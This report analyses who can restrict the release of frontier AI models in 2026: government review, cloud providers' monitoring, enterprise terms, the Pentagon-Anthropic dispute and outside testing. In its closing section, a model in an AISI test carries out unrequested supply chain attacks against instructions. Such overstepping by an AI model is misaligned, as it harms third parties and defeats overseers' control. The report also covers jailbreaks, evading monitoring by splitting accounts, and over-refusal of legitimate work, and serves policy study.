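| Director of National Intelligence | Leads the Super Intelligence Force |

Officials responsible for cyber defence want to keep models that are good at hacking away from attackers, but they also want defenders to get them early. The June order asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access where appropriate. A long review delays their access, while a wide release gives criminals the same abilities if the safeguards fail.

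The NSA's director has reasons to care about a model beyond the danger to the public, because the agency both breaks into foreign networks and defends against break-ins. A spy agency can use an unknown software flaw only until somebody repairs it, whereas defenders want it repaired as soon as possible. The June order provides for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but the White House has not published those limits. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill to put oversight under civilian leadership, and told Nolan that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus." The Pentagon is also a customer of AI companies, which gives it interests of its own.

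Competition with China supports both stricter and looser limits. Officials restricted Fable 5 partly because they feared that Chinese military intelligence would use it. But when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and it performed nearly as well as the American models, David Sacks warned that the United States would lose the AI race if it burdened itself with rules. Senate Democrats said the administration's unclear rules were driving American companies to Chinese AI, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). The voluntary framework does little about Chinese models, because their developers don't need Washington's goodwill. It relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces," according to a source quoted in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

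Rivalry between agencies makes these disagreements harder to settle. Infighting delayed the June order for weeks, as officials disagreed over how strict and how compulsory the testing should be. The Commerce Department then acted against Anthropic, while White House offices approached OpenAI and Lutnick asked for more sign-offs. Gold reported that companies were confused about who was in charge. The Super Intelligence Force could reduce that confusion, but its members come from departments with different interests.

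### Could the government legally block a model?

If the government made its approval compulsory, a developer could argue that this violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something before a court has found it unlawful. The best-known dispute over software began in the early 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, because the rules treated strong encryption as a weapon.

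Bernstein sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court ruled 2–1 that the licensing rules, by then under the Commerce Department, were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not allow proper court review. The GPT-5.6 process was formally voluntary but had similar weaknesses.

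But the 1999 ruling is not a binding precedent, because the appeals court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before that rehearing took place, and the case went back to the lower court. The judge dismissed it in 2003, after government lawyers said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

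Even a binding ruling might not have covered AI models. The two judges reasoned that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and they did not hold that all software is speech. A model's weights are billions of numbers that no one can read in this way. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. The government could make the same argument about a model that breaks into computers.

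A developer publishing open weights would probably have a stronger claim than one selling access through its own servers, because its position is closer to Bernstein's. The Constitution might therefore give the most protection to open-weight releases, which are the hardest to undo.

Informal pressure can also be unconstitutional. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors were formally free to ignore the lists, but the Supreme Court found that the commission was censoring books in practice. A developer could make a similar argument about the government's requests if it could show that a model is protected speech and that officials had threatened the developer.

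A company that depends on the government's goodwill has little reason to bring such a case, and a customer may not get a ruling in time. Legion dropped its lawsuit over Fable 5 once Commerce lifted the controls. As in Bernstein's case, the government relaxed its restrictions before the courts had settled whether they were lawful.

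## What power do cloud providers and investors have?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the computers that frontier models run on, sell access to the models and own shares in the companies that develop them. Each can tighten deployment limits on its own platform. Their strongest power is to deny computing capacity to a developer whose model they consider too dangerous, or to refuse to sell that model. None has publicly done either. They have mostly relied on contracts and monitoring, though in June Amazon had a much larger effect by warning the government about Claude Fable 5.

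### What the cloud companies control

A developer that rents its chips can't train or run a model if the cloud provider withdraws them. The general terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let it ask customers to remove content that breaks the law or AWS's own rules. Large developers probably negotiate separate contracts, and enforcing such a clause against one of them would be very expensive for AWS. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) reports that Amazon's April investment in Anthropic came with a commitment to spend more than $100 billion on AWS infrastructure. With that much revenue at stake, AWS is unlikely to cut off Anthropic over a disputed safety test.

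A cloud provider could instead stop selling a model but let the developer keep using the provider's chips. That would be a weak limit, because customers could buy the model elsewhere. Anthropic sells Fable 5 directly and through all three clouds. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, when the US government lifted its controls, the model returned to Anthropic's own platforms first and to the clouds soon afterwards.

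Cloud providers routinely use their contract terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* explains that a company buying Claude through Amazon accepts Anthropic's licence, because Anthropic is formally the seller. A June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also required cloud customers to follow the cloud provider's policies. Anthropic and the cloud provider can therefore each add restrictions but can't waive the other's.

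Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* covers any model that Google designates as "Advanced AI", and customers must accept it separately for each project. The addendum allows Google to store customers' prompts and the model's answers outside their account for up to 30 days, and allows Google staff to read them if necessary. A firm that resells such a model must impose equivalent terms on its own customers. By November, Google Cloud had applied the addendum to every version of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and to OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models.

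Cloud providers have less say over which customers count as trustworthy. They know who pays each bill, but Anthropic chooses which partners may use Mythos and runs its own verification programme for cybersecurity users. Google Cloud did not support that programme in August but did by November, when customers who used the programme there had to accept the "Advanced AI" terms.

### Who sees the traffic?

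In 2024, Anthropic received figures on how much each customer used Claude through Google's cloud, but not what the customer wrote (Anthropic 2024). That changed with Fable 5, when Anthropic decided to require that requests be stored for at least 30 days on every platform, because some misuse shows up only across many requests (Anthropic, *Covered Models*).

When Fable 5 launched in June, customers who used it on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, where staff could review them. For every earlier model on Bedrock, that data had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

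By November AWS had taken over monitoring Fable traffic for abuse. It stores all the traffic for up to 30 days and searches it automatically, and its own staff may read what the system flags, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS's *Data retention* says the company no longer shares customers' content with any model developer. Google still required Fable 5 customers to share their content with Anthropic, and it is unclear why the two platforms' arrangements differed.

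Microsoft's role depends on the model. It monitors the models it sells itself, including OpenAI's. Its classifiers rate harmful content, and other software looks for patterns such as repeated jailbreak attempts. An AI model usually checks the flagged material, and a Microsoft employee may review it if the result is uncertain. Microsoft then emails the customer, who normally gets a chance to explain before losing access. In an answer in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Microsoft employee Singh (2025) says OpenAI can't see the stored prompts. But for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, Microsoft names Anthropic as the company that processes the data, while Microsoft runs the connection and handles customers' identities.

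The table compares the standard terms. The last column shows which company can suspend the customer under those terms, although Anthropic says its own enforcement systems cover all Fable traffic.

| Model and platform | What is stored | Who looks for misuse | Who can suspend access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google and Anthropic | Google |
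| Claude Fable in Microsoft Foundry | All traffic, at least 30 days | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS | AWS |
| OpenAI's newest models on Google Cloud | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google and OpenAI | Google |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft Azure | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days (as of 2025) | Microsoft | Microsoft |

A careful attacker could exploit these differences by planning a break-in across three accounts, one on Bedrock, one on Google Cloud and one with Anthropic directly. Anthropic could compare the Google Cloud account with its own, but AWS would hold the evidence from Bedrock. AWS could warn Anthropic without passing on the content, but it doesn't promise to do so in its published data terms.

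Customers can also negotiate weaker monitoring. Microsoft lets some customers with very sensitive data opt out of human review, and admits that it may then detect abuse less accurately. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, a customer who wants to use Fable with no storage needs an exemption, and the developer has a say in who gets one.

### What shares buy

Investors' formal rights are often smaller than their stakes suggest. The New York Times reported in March 2025, citing court filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to observe board meetings. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the two companies revised their agreement in October 2025, but OpenAI's non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint the directors.

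An investor can still have a lot of influence without votes. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. But Microsoft and OpenAI's staff pressed the board to take him back, and it did, as GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* recounts. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, so the board risked losing most of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's chief executive makes its release decisions, so Microsoft helped determine who would make them, although the dispute wasn't about a particular release.

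Microsoft also had a more direct role through a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. The two companies established the board's procedures in 2021. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or before either company put it into another product. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the companies had used this process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

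In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If this is accurate, OpenAI could do little to stop its investor, because Microsoft already had the model and a search engine to put it in.

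It is unclear whether the joint board still operates. The companies did not mention it when they announced their revised agreement in October 2025, and the sign-off chain that OpenAI published that year does not include Microsoft. Amazon and Google now sell OpenAI's models too, so even an active joint board would include only one of the three big cloud providers that sell them.

### Could cloud providers act as a checkpoint?

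Some researchers want governments to use cloud providers to enforce rules on AI. *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023) proposes that the US government track data centres that can train frontier models and set minimum security standards for these centres. The centres would also have to check the identity of anyone using large amounts of computing power, much as banks check their customers.

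*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes four jobs for cloud providers: securing models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing and acting against those who break the rules. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can rent out that many. A regulator could therefore watch a handful of providers instead of every possible developer.

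A provider could do some of this without reading a customer's data. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 chips for 100 days, and each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. That comes to about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold in California's SB 53. The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its billing records, and can estimate how fast the chips ran. Power use and network traffic can also help it tell a large training run from the everyday running of a finished model.

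But these measurements don't show whether the model is dangerous. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that better training methods will let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. A customer could also divide a training run among several providers, or rent chips through shell companies. The method is weakest for open-weight models, because someone who runs one on rented chips to write malware may look like someone who runs it to answer customers' emails.

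A cloud provider may know little about how customers use its services. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records but not the customer's content. It was able to stop the services once journalists had told it what to look for. A provider that only rents out chips would have the same difficulty detecting a dangerous model, though this case didn't involve one.

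A provider sees much more when it sells a hosted model, because the prompts pass through its systems. This access raises the privacy objection, because logs used to catch an attacker also contain the work of thousands of honest customers. That work may include a bank's security plans or a patient's records, and every copy is another target for thieves.

Using cloud providers to check AI training runs would give more power to companies that already have a great deal of it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could afford the staff and software more easily than a small provider. They would also learn about their competitors' training runs. Google develops frontier models on its own computers, so it would be checking itself. An independent regulator could inspect the providers, but it would need enough technical staff to know when a provider was wrong.

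The case is stronger for giving providers narrow duties, such as verifying their largest customers and keeping records of the biggest training runs. Providers already have most of the information they would need for these tasks. A regulator could not use the results to determine how much risk from a finished model is tolerable, and providers have no special expertise in deciding that.

### The landlord's own interests

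Amazon has committed roughly $13 billion to Anthropic, according to Tech Times. Amazon also makes chips that Anthropic uses for training, and its Nova models compete with Claude for business customers. Britain's competition authority examined the investment in 2024 and cleared it because the deal did not meet the legal test for a merger. The decision did not cover whether Amazon could be impartial about the safety of Anthropic's models.

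Amazon had conflicting interests in the June dispute. A ban on Fable 5 might have sent some customers to Nova, but it also cost Amazon sales on Bedrock and threatened the value of its stake. Amazon also sells cloud services to the government, so it had a reason to appear helpful to officials. The public evidence doesn't show which of these motives, if any, mattered. Amazon may just have been worried about what its researchers had found.

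Google has a less obvious conflict of interest in its monitoring terms. When large customers with a negotiated master agreement use the "Cyber Permissive" version of Google's own Gemini 4 Argon model, Google keeps the logs inside the customer's own environment and has no right to have staff read them. If the same customers choose Claude Fable or GPT Astra, the standard terms let Google store everything outside their account and allow human review. These customers therefore get more privacy if they buy Google's model, though the other models' developers may be responsible for some of the difference, since Anthropic itself insists on storage and sharing.

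Free Press Journal reported that Microsoft offered Fable 5 to businesses in June while restricting its own employees' use of the model because of Anthropic's data storage.

A company's conflict of interest is a reason to check its warning, but not to dismiss it, because other testers can repeat a jailbreak whatever the company's motives. In June, even Anthropic's chosen reviewer agreed that Amazon's technique worked. Silence is harder to deal with. A cloud provider may lose money by reporting a serious flaw in a model it sells, and outsiders can't check a finding that it keeps to itself. The monitoring terms that Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish cover misuse by customers, and don't require the cloud provider to tell anyone when its own researchers find a flaw.

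## What do large customers bargain for?

Banks, hospitals, security firms and government departments can buy AI models on terms that ordinary subscribers don't get. They bargain mainly for early access to new models, fewer refusals of legitimate work, control of their own data, and a service that won't suddenly stop. Each of these can weaken a safeguard. If a model is dangerous, early access puts it in more hands. Fewer refusals also help anyone who steals a customer's password. When customers keep their data private, the developer can't search it for misuse. A developer that promises to keep a model running unchanged can't easily withdraw or repair it after finding a danger.

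The customer with the most leverage is the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. It got most of these things from Anthropic and then demanded that the company drop its last two restrictions. When Anthropic refused, the department tried to cut it off from every defence contractor as well.

### Early access to Mythos

Early access became much more valuable in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) reported that the model had found flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that Anthropic argued attackers could exploit a broad release. The company instead offered the model through Project Glasswing to more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux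 Foundation, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers because it expected similar abilities to spread before long and wanted software companies to have time to prepare. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the restriction seemed necessary. But companies had only two months before Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public.

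By Anthropic's own count, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic said that checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws now took longer than finding them. Attackers could use any list that includes unrepaired flaws. Anthropic at first bound its partners to confidentiality, but in May it let them publish their findings, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

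In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Those requirements matter more as the group grows. If each member has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an intruder use its account, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year is about 39% with 50 members and about 87% with 200.

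Through Daybreak, OpenAI's counterpart, individuals can verify their identity to get trusted access for security work, organisations can apply on behalf of their staff, and security vendors can apply to a separate partner programme (jakubfras, *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*). Under the terms in OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, a vendor can build approved abilities into a product that gives limited outputs, or have its own trained staff operate the model and deliver the results. Both arrangements help many more defenders without giving each of them direct access to a powerful hacking tool.

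OpenAI also founded Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to help volunteers who maintain widely used free software. More than 30 projects had joined by June, including cURL and the programming languages Python and Go, according to ITPro. These maintainers have little money to bargain with, so they depend on AI developers choosing to help.

Firms outside these programmes have reason to complain. A small security company that Anthropic didn't invite had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks without a tool that both had. OpenAI tells applicants that it will contact them if their plans are "a good fit", so a rejected firm wouldn't learn much about what it lacked. Foreign governments have been shut out too. The developers don't always make the final choice, since the US government approved the first customers for GPT-5.6.

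### Fewer refusals

Safeguards that block dangerous requests also block some legitimate ones, especially from people whose normal work resembles an attack. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

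The harm done by such refusals is hard to measure. The court's account of the CDC episode includes no estimate of lost work, and when Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests, it didn't say how many. Even a count of wrong refusals would be an incomplete measure, because a security team that waits a day for permission to analyse a virus may lose far more than a programmer who has to rephrase a question.

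Honest users get most of the refusals because malicious requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of harmless requests. It will block 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. At a hospital or security firm that the developer has vetted, the share of malicious requests should be even lower, so nearly every refusal will be a mistake.

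This is the best argument for giving vetted customers a more permissive model. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses legitimate security work less often and helps with tasks such as taking apart compiled programs to study malware, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. OpenAI kept stricter controls on the more permissive abilities. Vetting then has to prevent much of the misuse that refusals prevented before, and it does not stop a dishonest employee or a thief with a working password.

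### Whose servers hold the data?

Anthropic's rule that it would store all Fable 5 traffic for at least 30 days caused a much more open fight. Many large customers had already negotiated agreements that Anthropic would keep none of their data. The new rule overrode those agreements for the new models and allowed no opt-out, as Forrester warned business readers in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

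Anthropic had a good reason for the rule, since some misuse shows up only across many requests. Stored data also helps reveal stolen passwords, because a thief uses an account differently from its owner.

A law firm can't freely let a supplier's staff read privileged letters to its clients, and a drug company has similar duties over safety reports. A bank that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its customers and rewrite contracts. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it discussed these problems with more than 100 customers, and that the conversations included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

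The result was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September with Fable 5.1 and planned to introduce in phases from the autumn. It works in three steps:

1. The customer stores its prompts and the model's answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as hacking, work on biological weapons or stolen passwords.
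3. The systems send any warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the data.

This keeps most of the benefit of storage while respecting the customers' confidentiality rules. Its weak point is the third step. A bank has strong reason to act on a warning that someone has stolen its password, but a company whose managers are misusing the model might ignore a warning. It is also unclear from Anthropic's announcement how well the system would connect warnings from several customers if one attacker had broken into all of them.

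Until the new system was ready, Anthropic made a larger concession by letting eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data storage, although the same announcement says that effective detection requires storage. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the reversal to pressure from business customers. According to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, so customers who disliked Anthropic's terms had an alternative. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that customers without special permission still had to accept 30 days of storage. The safeguard was therefore weakest, for a time, at companies with enough bargaining power to get an exception.

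### A model its developer can't switch off

Fable 5's disappearance in June showed businesses the risk of relying on one model. A customer can protect itself by keeping a second supplier ready or by asking for a version that the developer promises not to change. The second option is riskier for everyone else, because a developer may need to change a model quickly when someone finds a serious jailbreak.

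Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users, is an extreme example of this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that once the Pentagon or one of its contractors has installed the model, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic also can't see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores a monitoring system assigns to them, and that system can't block anything. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it.

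For safety purposes, Claude Gov is a bit like an open-weight model with a single user, because Anthropic can't recall the current version, though it can decline to supply the next one. Anthropic's remaining limits on military use were contractual promises, and it had no technical means of checking whether the Pentagon kept them.

### The Pentagon's demand

By January 2026 those promises were already looser than the ones Anthropic asked of businesses. Under them, the Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Despite these limits, the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

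In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every AI contract.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said the government might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions because the model was essential to national security.

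Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

The wider ban gave the Pentagon far more leverage than its $200 million contract with Anthropic did. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government didn't rebut the estimate.

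### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the Pentagon under the other law.

| Question | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
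| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Did officials retaliate against Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, they acted because it refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | She set aside the label and the ban on all business with contractors | The judges upheld the label, 2–1 |

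Judge Lin thought the Pentagon's conduct didn't match its stated fears. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, though she accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from anyone it liked.

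The D.C. Circuit majority saw a real security problem behind an ordinary contract dispute. The law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the judges reasoned that Anthropic does something like this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. They didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that its motive was irrelevant, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also didn't matter to them that Anthropic had no remote off switch, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would train each one.

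The ruling bars contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work but doesn't bar other federal agencies from using it, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The effect may be wider in practice. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a contractor whose accounting software has Claude built in. If the contractor can't tell whether the software counts as part of its defence work, it may remove Claude everywhere.

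Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, but its record of reversing rulings that favoured the executive suggests it will probably agree to a rehearing (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

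### May a supplier limit what a government does?

The government's best argument is that elected officials, acting within the law, should decide how the military fights, and that an unelected company shouldn't be able to rule out a lawful operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) adds that commanders can't plan with confidence when the supplier of a critical tool reserves control over some of its lawful uses. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, a government lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon feared an "operational veto" and restrictions inside the software that it didn't know about.

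The fear of hidden restrictions is reasonable. Training shapes a model's behaviour in ways that tests can miss, and a refusal during a battle could get people killed. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which Michael took as a sign that the company might one day disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. But hidden behaviour is a problem with every large AI model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. The risk of hidden behaviour is therefore a better reason to test all models carefully than to ban one.

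Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its own model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose and kill targets by itself. On surveillance, he argued that "lawful" is too weak a limit because AI makes possible things that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing laws. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain scattered records about millions of people, and a model could combine them into a detailed account of each person's life. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, supported Anthropic in court with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

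Amodei also said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Michael disputed this, saying Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called in real time. That sounds like a role in operations, even if Anthropic meant it as a concession.

A supplier's limit seems legitimate when the customer knows about it in advance and can buy elsewhere. Both were true here, since the restrictions were in the contract and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If every capable developer imposed the same restriction, developers would really have the veto he complained of, and the argument for letting Congress decide would be much stronger.

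The supply chain label is harder to defend than a decision to buy from another company. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security. The National Law Review points out that the majority's reading could cover an ordinary software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. If the ruling stands, any developer that wants to sell to the Pentagon will have a strong reason to give up its deployment limits before being asked.

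### Who pays when a permitted use causes harm?

Usage restrictions also affect who pays after an accident. If a customer breaks the developer's rules, the developer can blame the customer and may have a contractual right to recover its costs. If the contract allows every lawful use, the developer can't make that argument. Developers therefore have a financial as well as an ethical reason to restrict risky uses.

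Standard contracts give business customers limited protection. Large developers commonly promise to cover a customer's costs if someone sues over copyright in a model's answers (an indemnity). For most other losses, they cap what they will pay, often at about a year's fees. Suppose a company pays $2 million a year for a model, and faulty code written by the model causes a $50 million breakdown. The developer would pay at most $2 million, and the customer would bear the rest. A very large customer can negotiate a higher cap. The cap binds only the two companies, so an injured outsider can still sue either of them for negligence.

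In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. A developer selling a general-purpose model might fail the first condition, because no official specified in detail how the model should behave. Speaking up about dangers, as Anthropic did about autonomous weapons, helps a supplier meet the third.

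Insurance may not cover the rest. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses, written by the insurance data company Verisk, that exclude injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The clauses are optional, so coverage depends on the policy. Many cyber insurance policies also exclude war and severe attacks by foreign states, which are among the worst possible results of misusing a strong hacking model.

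Some specialist insurers sell cover for AI failures. They could become another check on releases by charging more for a poorly protected model or refusing to insure it. That would work best for frequent, moderate losses, where insurers can learn from past claims. For a catastrophe, they have almost no past claims, and the damage could far exceed any policy's limit.

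## Can outside researchers stop a release?

Outside researchers cannot stop a company from releasing a model. They can find and report a danger, but someone else has to act on it. Claude Fable 5 went offline in June because Amazon took its researchers' findings to officials who had the power to order a shutdown. A university team with the same findings would probably have had to send them to Anthropic and wait for the company to act.

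### Who tests, and on what terms

Companies invite some testers, governments run their own institutes, and other researchers test models without asking anyone.

| Tester | Usual access | Who pays | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited by the company | Often before release, sometimes with safeguards off | The company, donors or both | Whatever their agreement with the company allows |
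| Government institute | Often before release, sometimes with safeguards off | Taxpayers | Its own findings, within its agreement with the company |
| Independent researcher | The same product as any customer | An employer, a grant or a bounty | Anything that the law and the company's terms allow |

None of these testers can make a company act on a result. A company may have promised in its safety framework to stop if a model reaches some threshold, but the company also decides whether a test shows that it has. The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluation and Illinois will require audits, but neither gives outsiders a vote on the release.

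OpenAI asks outside testers to measure dangerous abilities, review its methods, and try a model on real tasks from their field. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often get little time and limited access and information, and that the EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Contracts can also bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

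Outside researchers are funded in different ways. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has traditionally relied on donations and taken no fee from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Faculty, by contrast, is a business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

Government institutes also depend on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls its agreements with both bodies voluntary, and credits the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with finding two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledges that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested. The time AISI's testers needed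 to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. AISI's report makes no policy recommendations and leaves ministers and companies to decide whether several hours is enough.

Independent researchers can look for jailbreaks in a released product, but unless the model is open-weight, they usually can't switch off its safeguards to see what it can do without them.

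### AISI's test of Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results on 28 September. It gave the model a hacking exercise inside a simulation to see whether it stayed within the exercise. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply chain attack, which targets software that other people's systems rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

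AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity, and no attack affected a live system. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reported that the testers also gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The 29.2% figure was therefore measured under conditions that encouraged the behaviour, and is weak evidence of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use.

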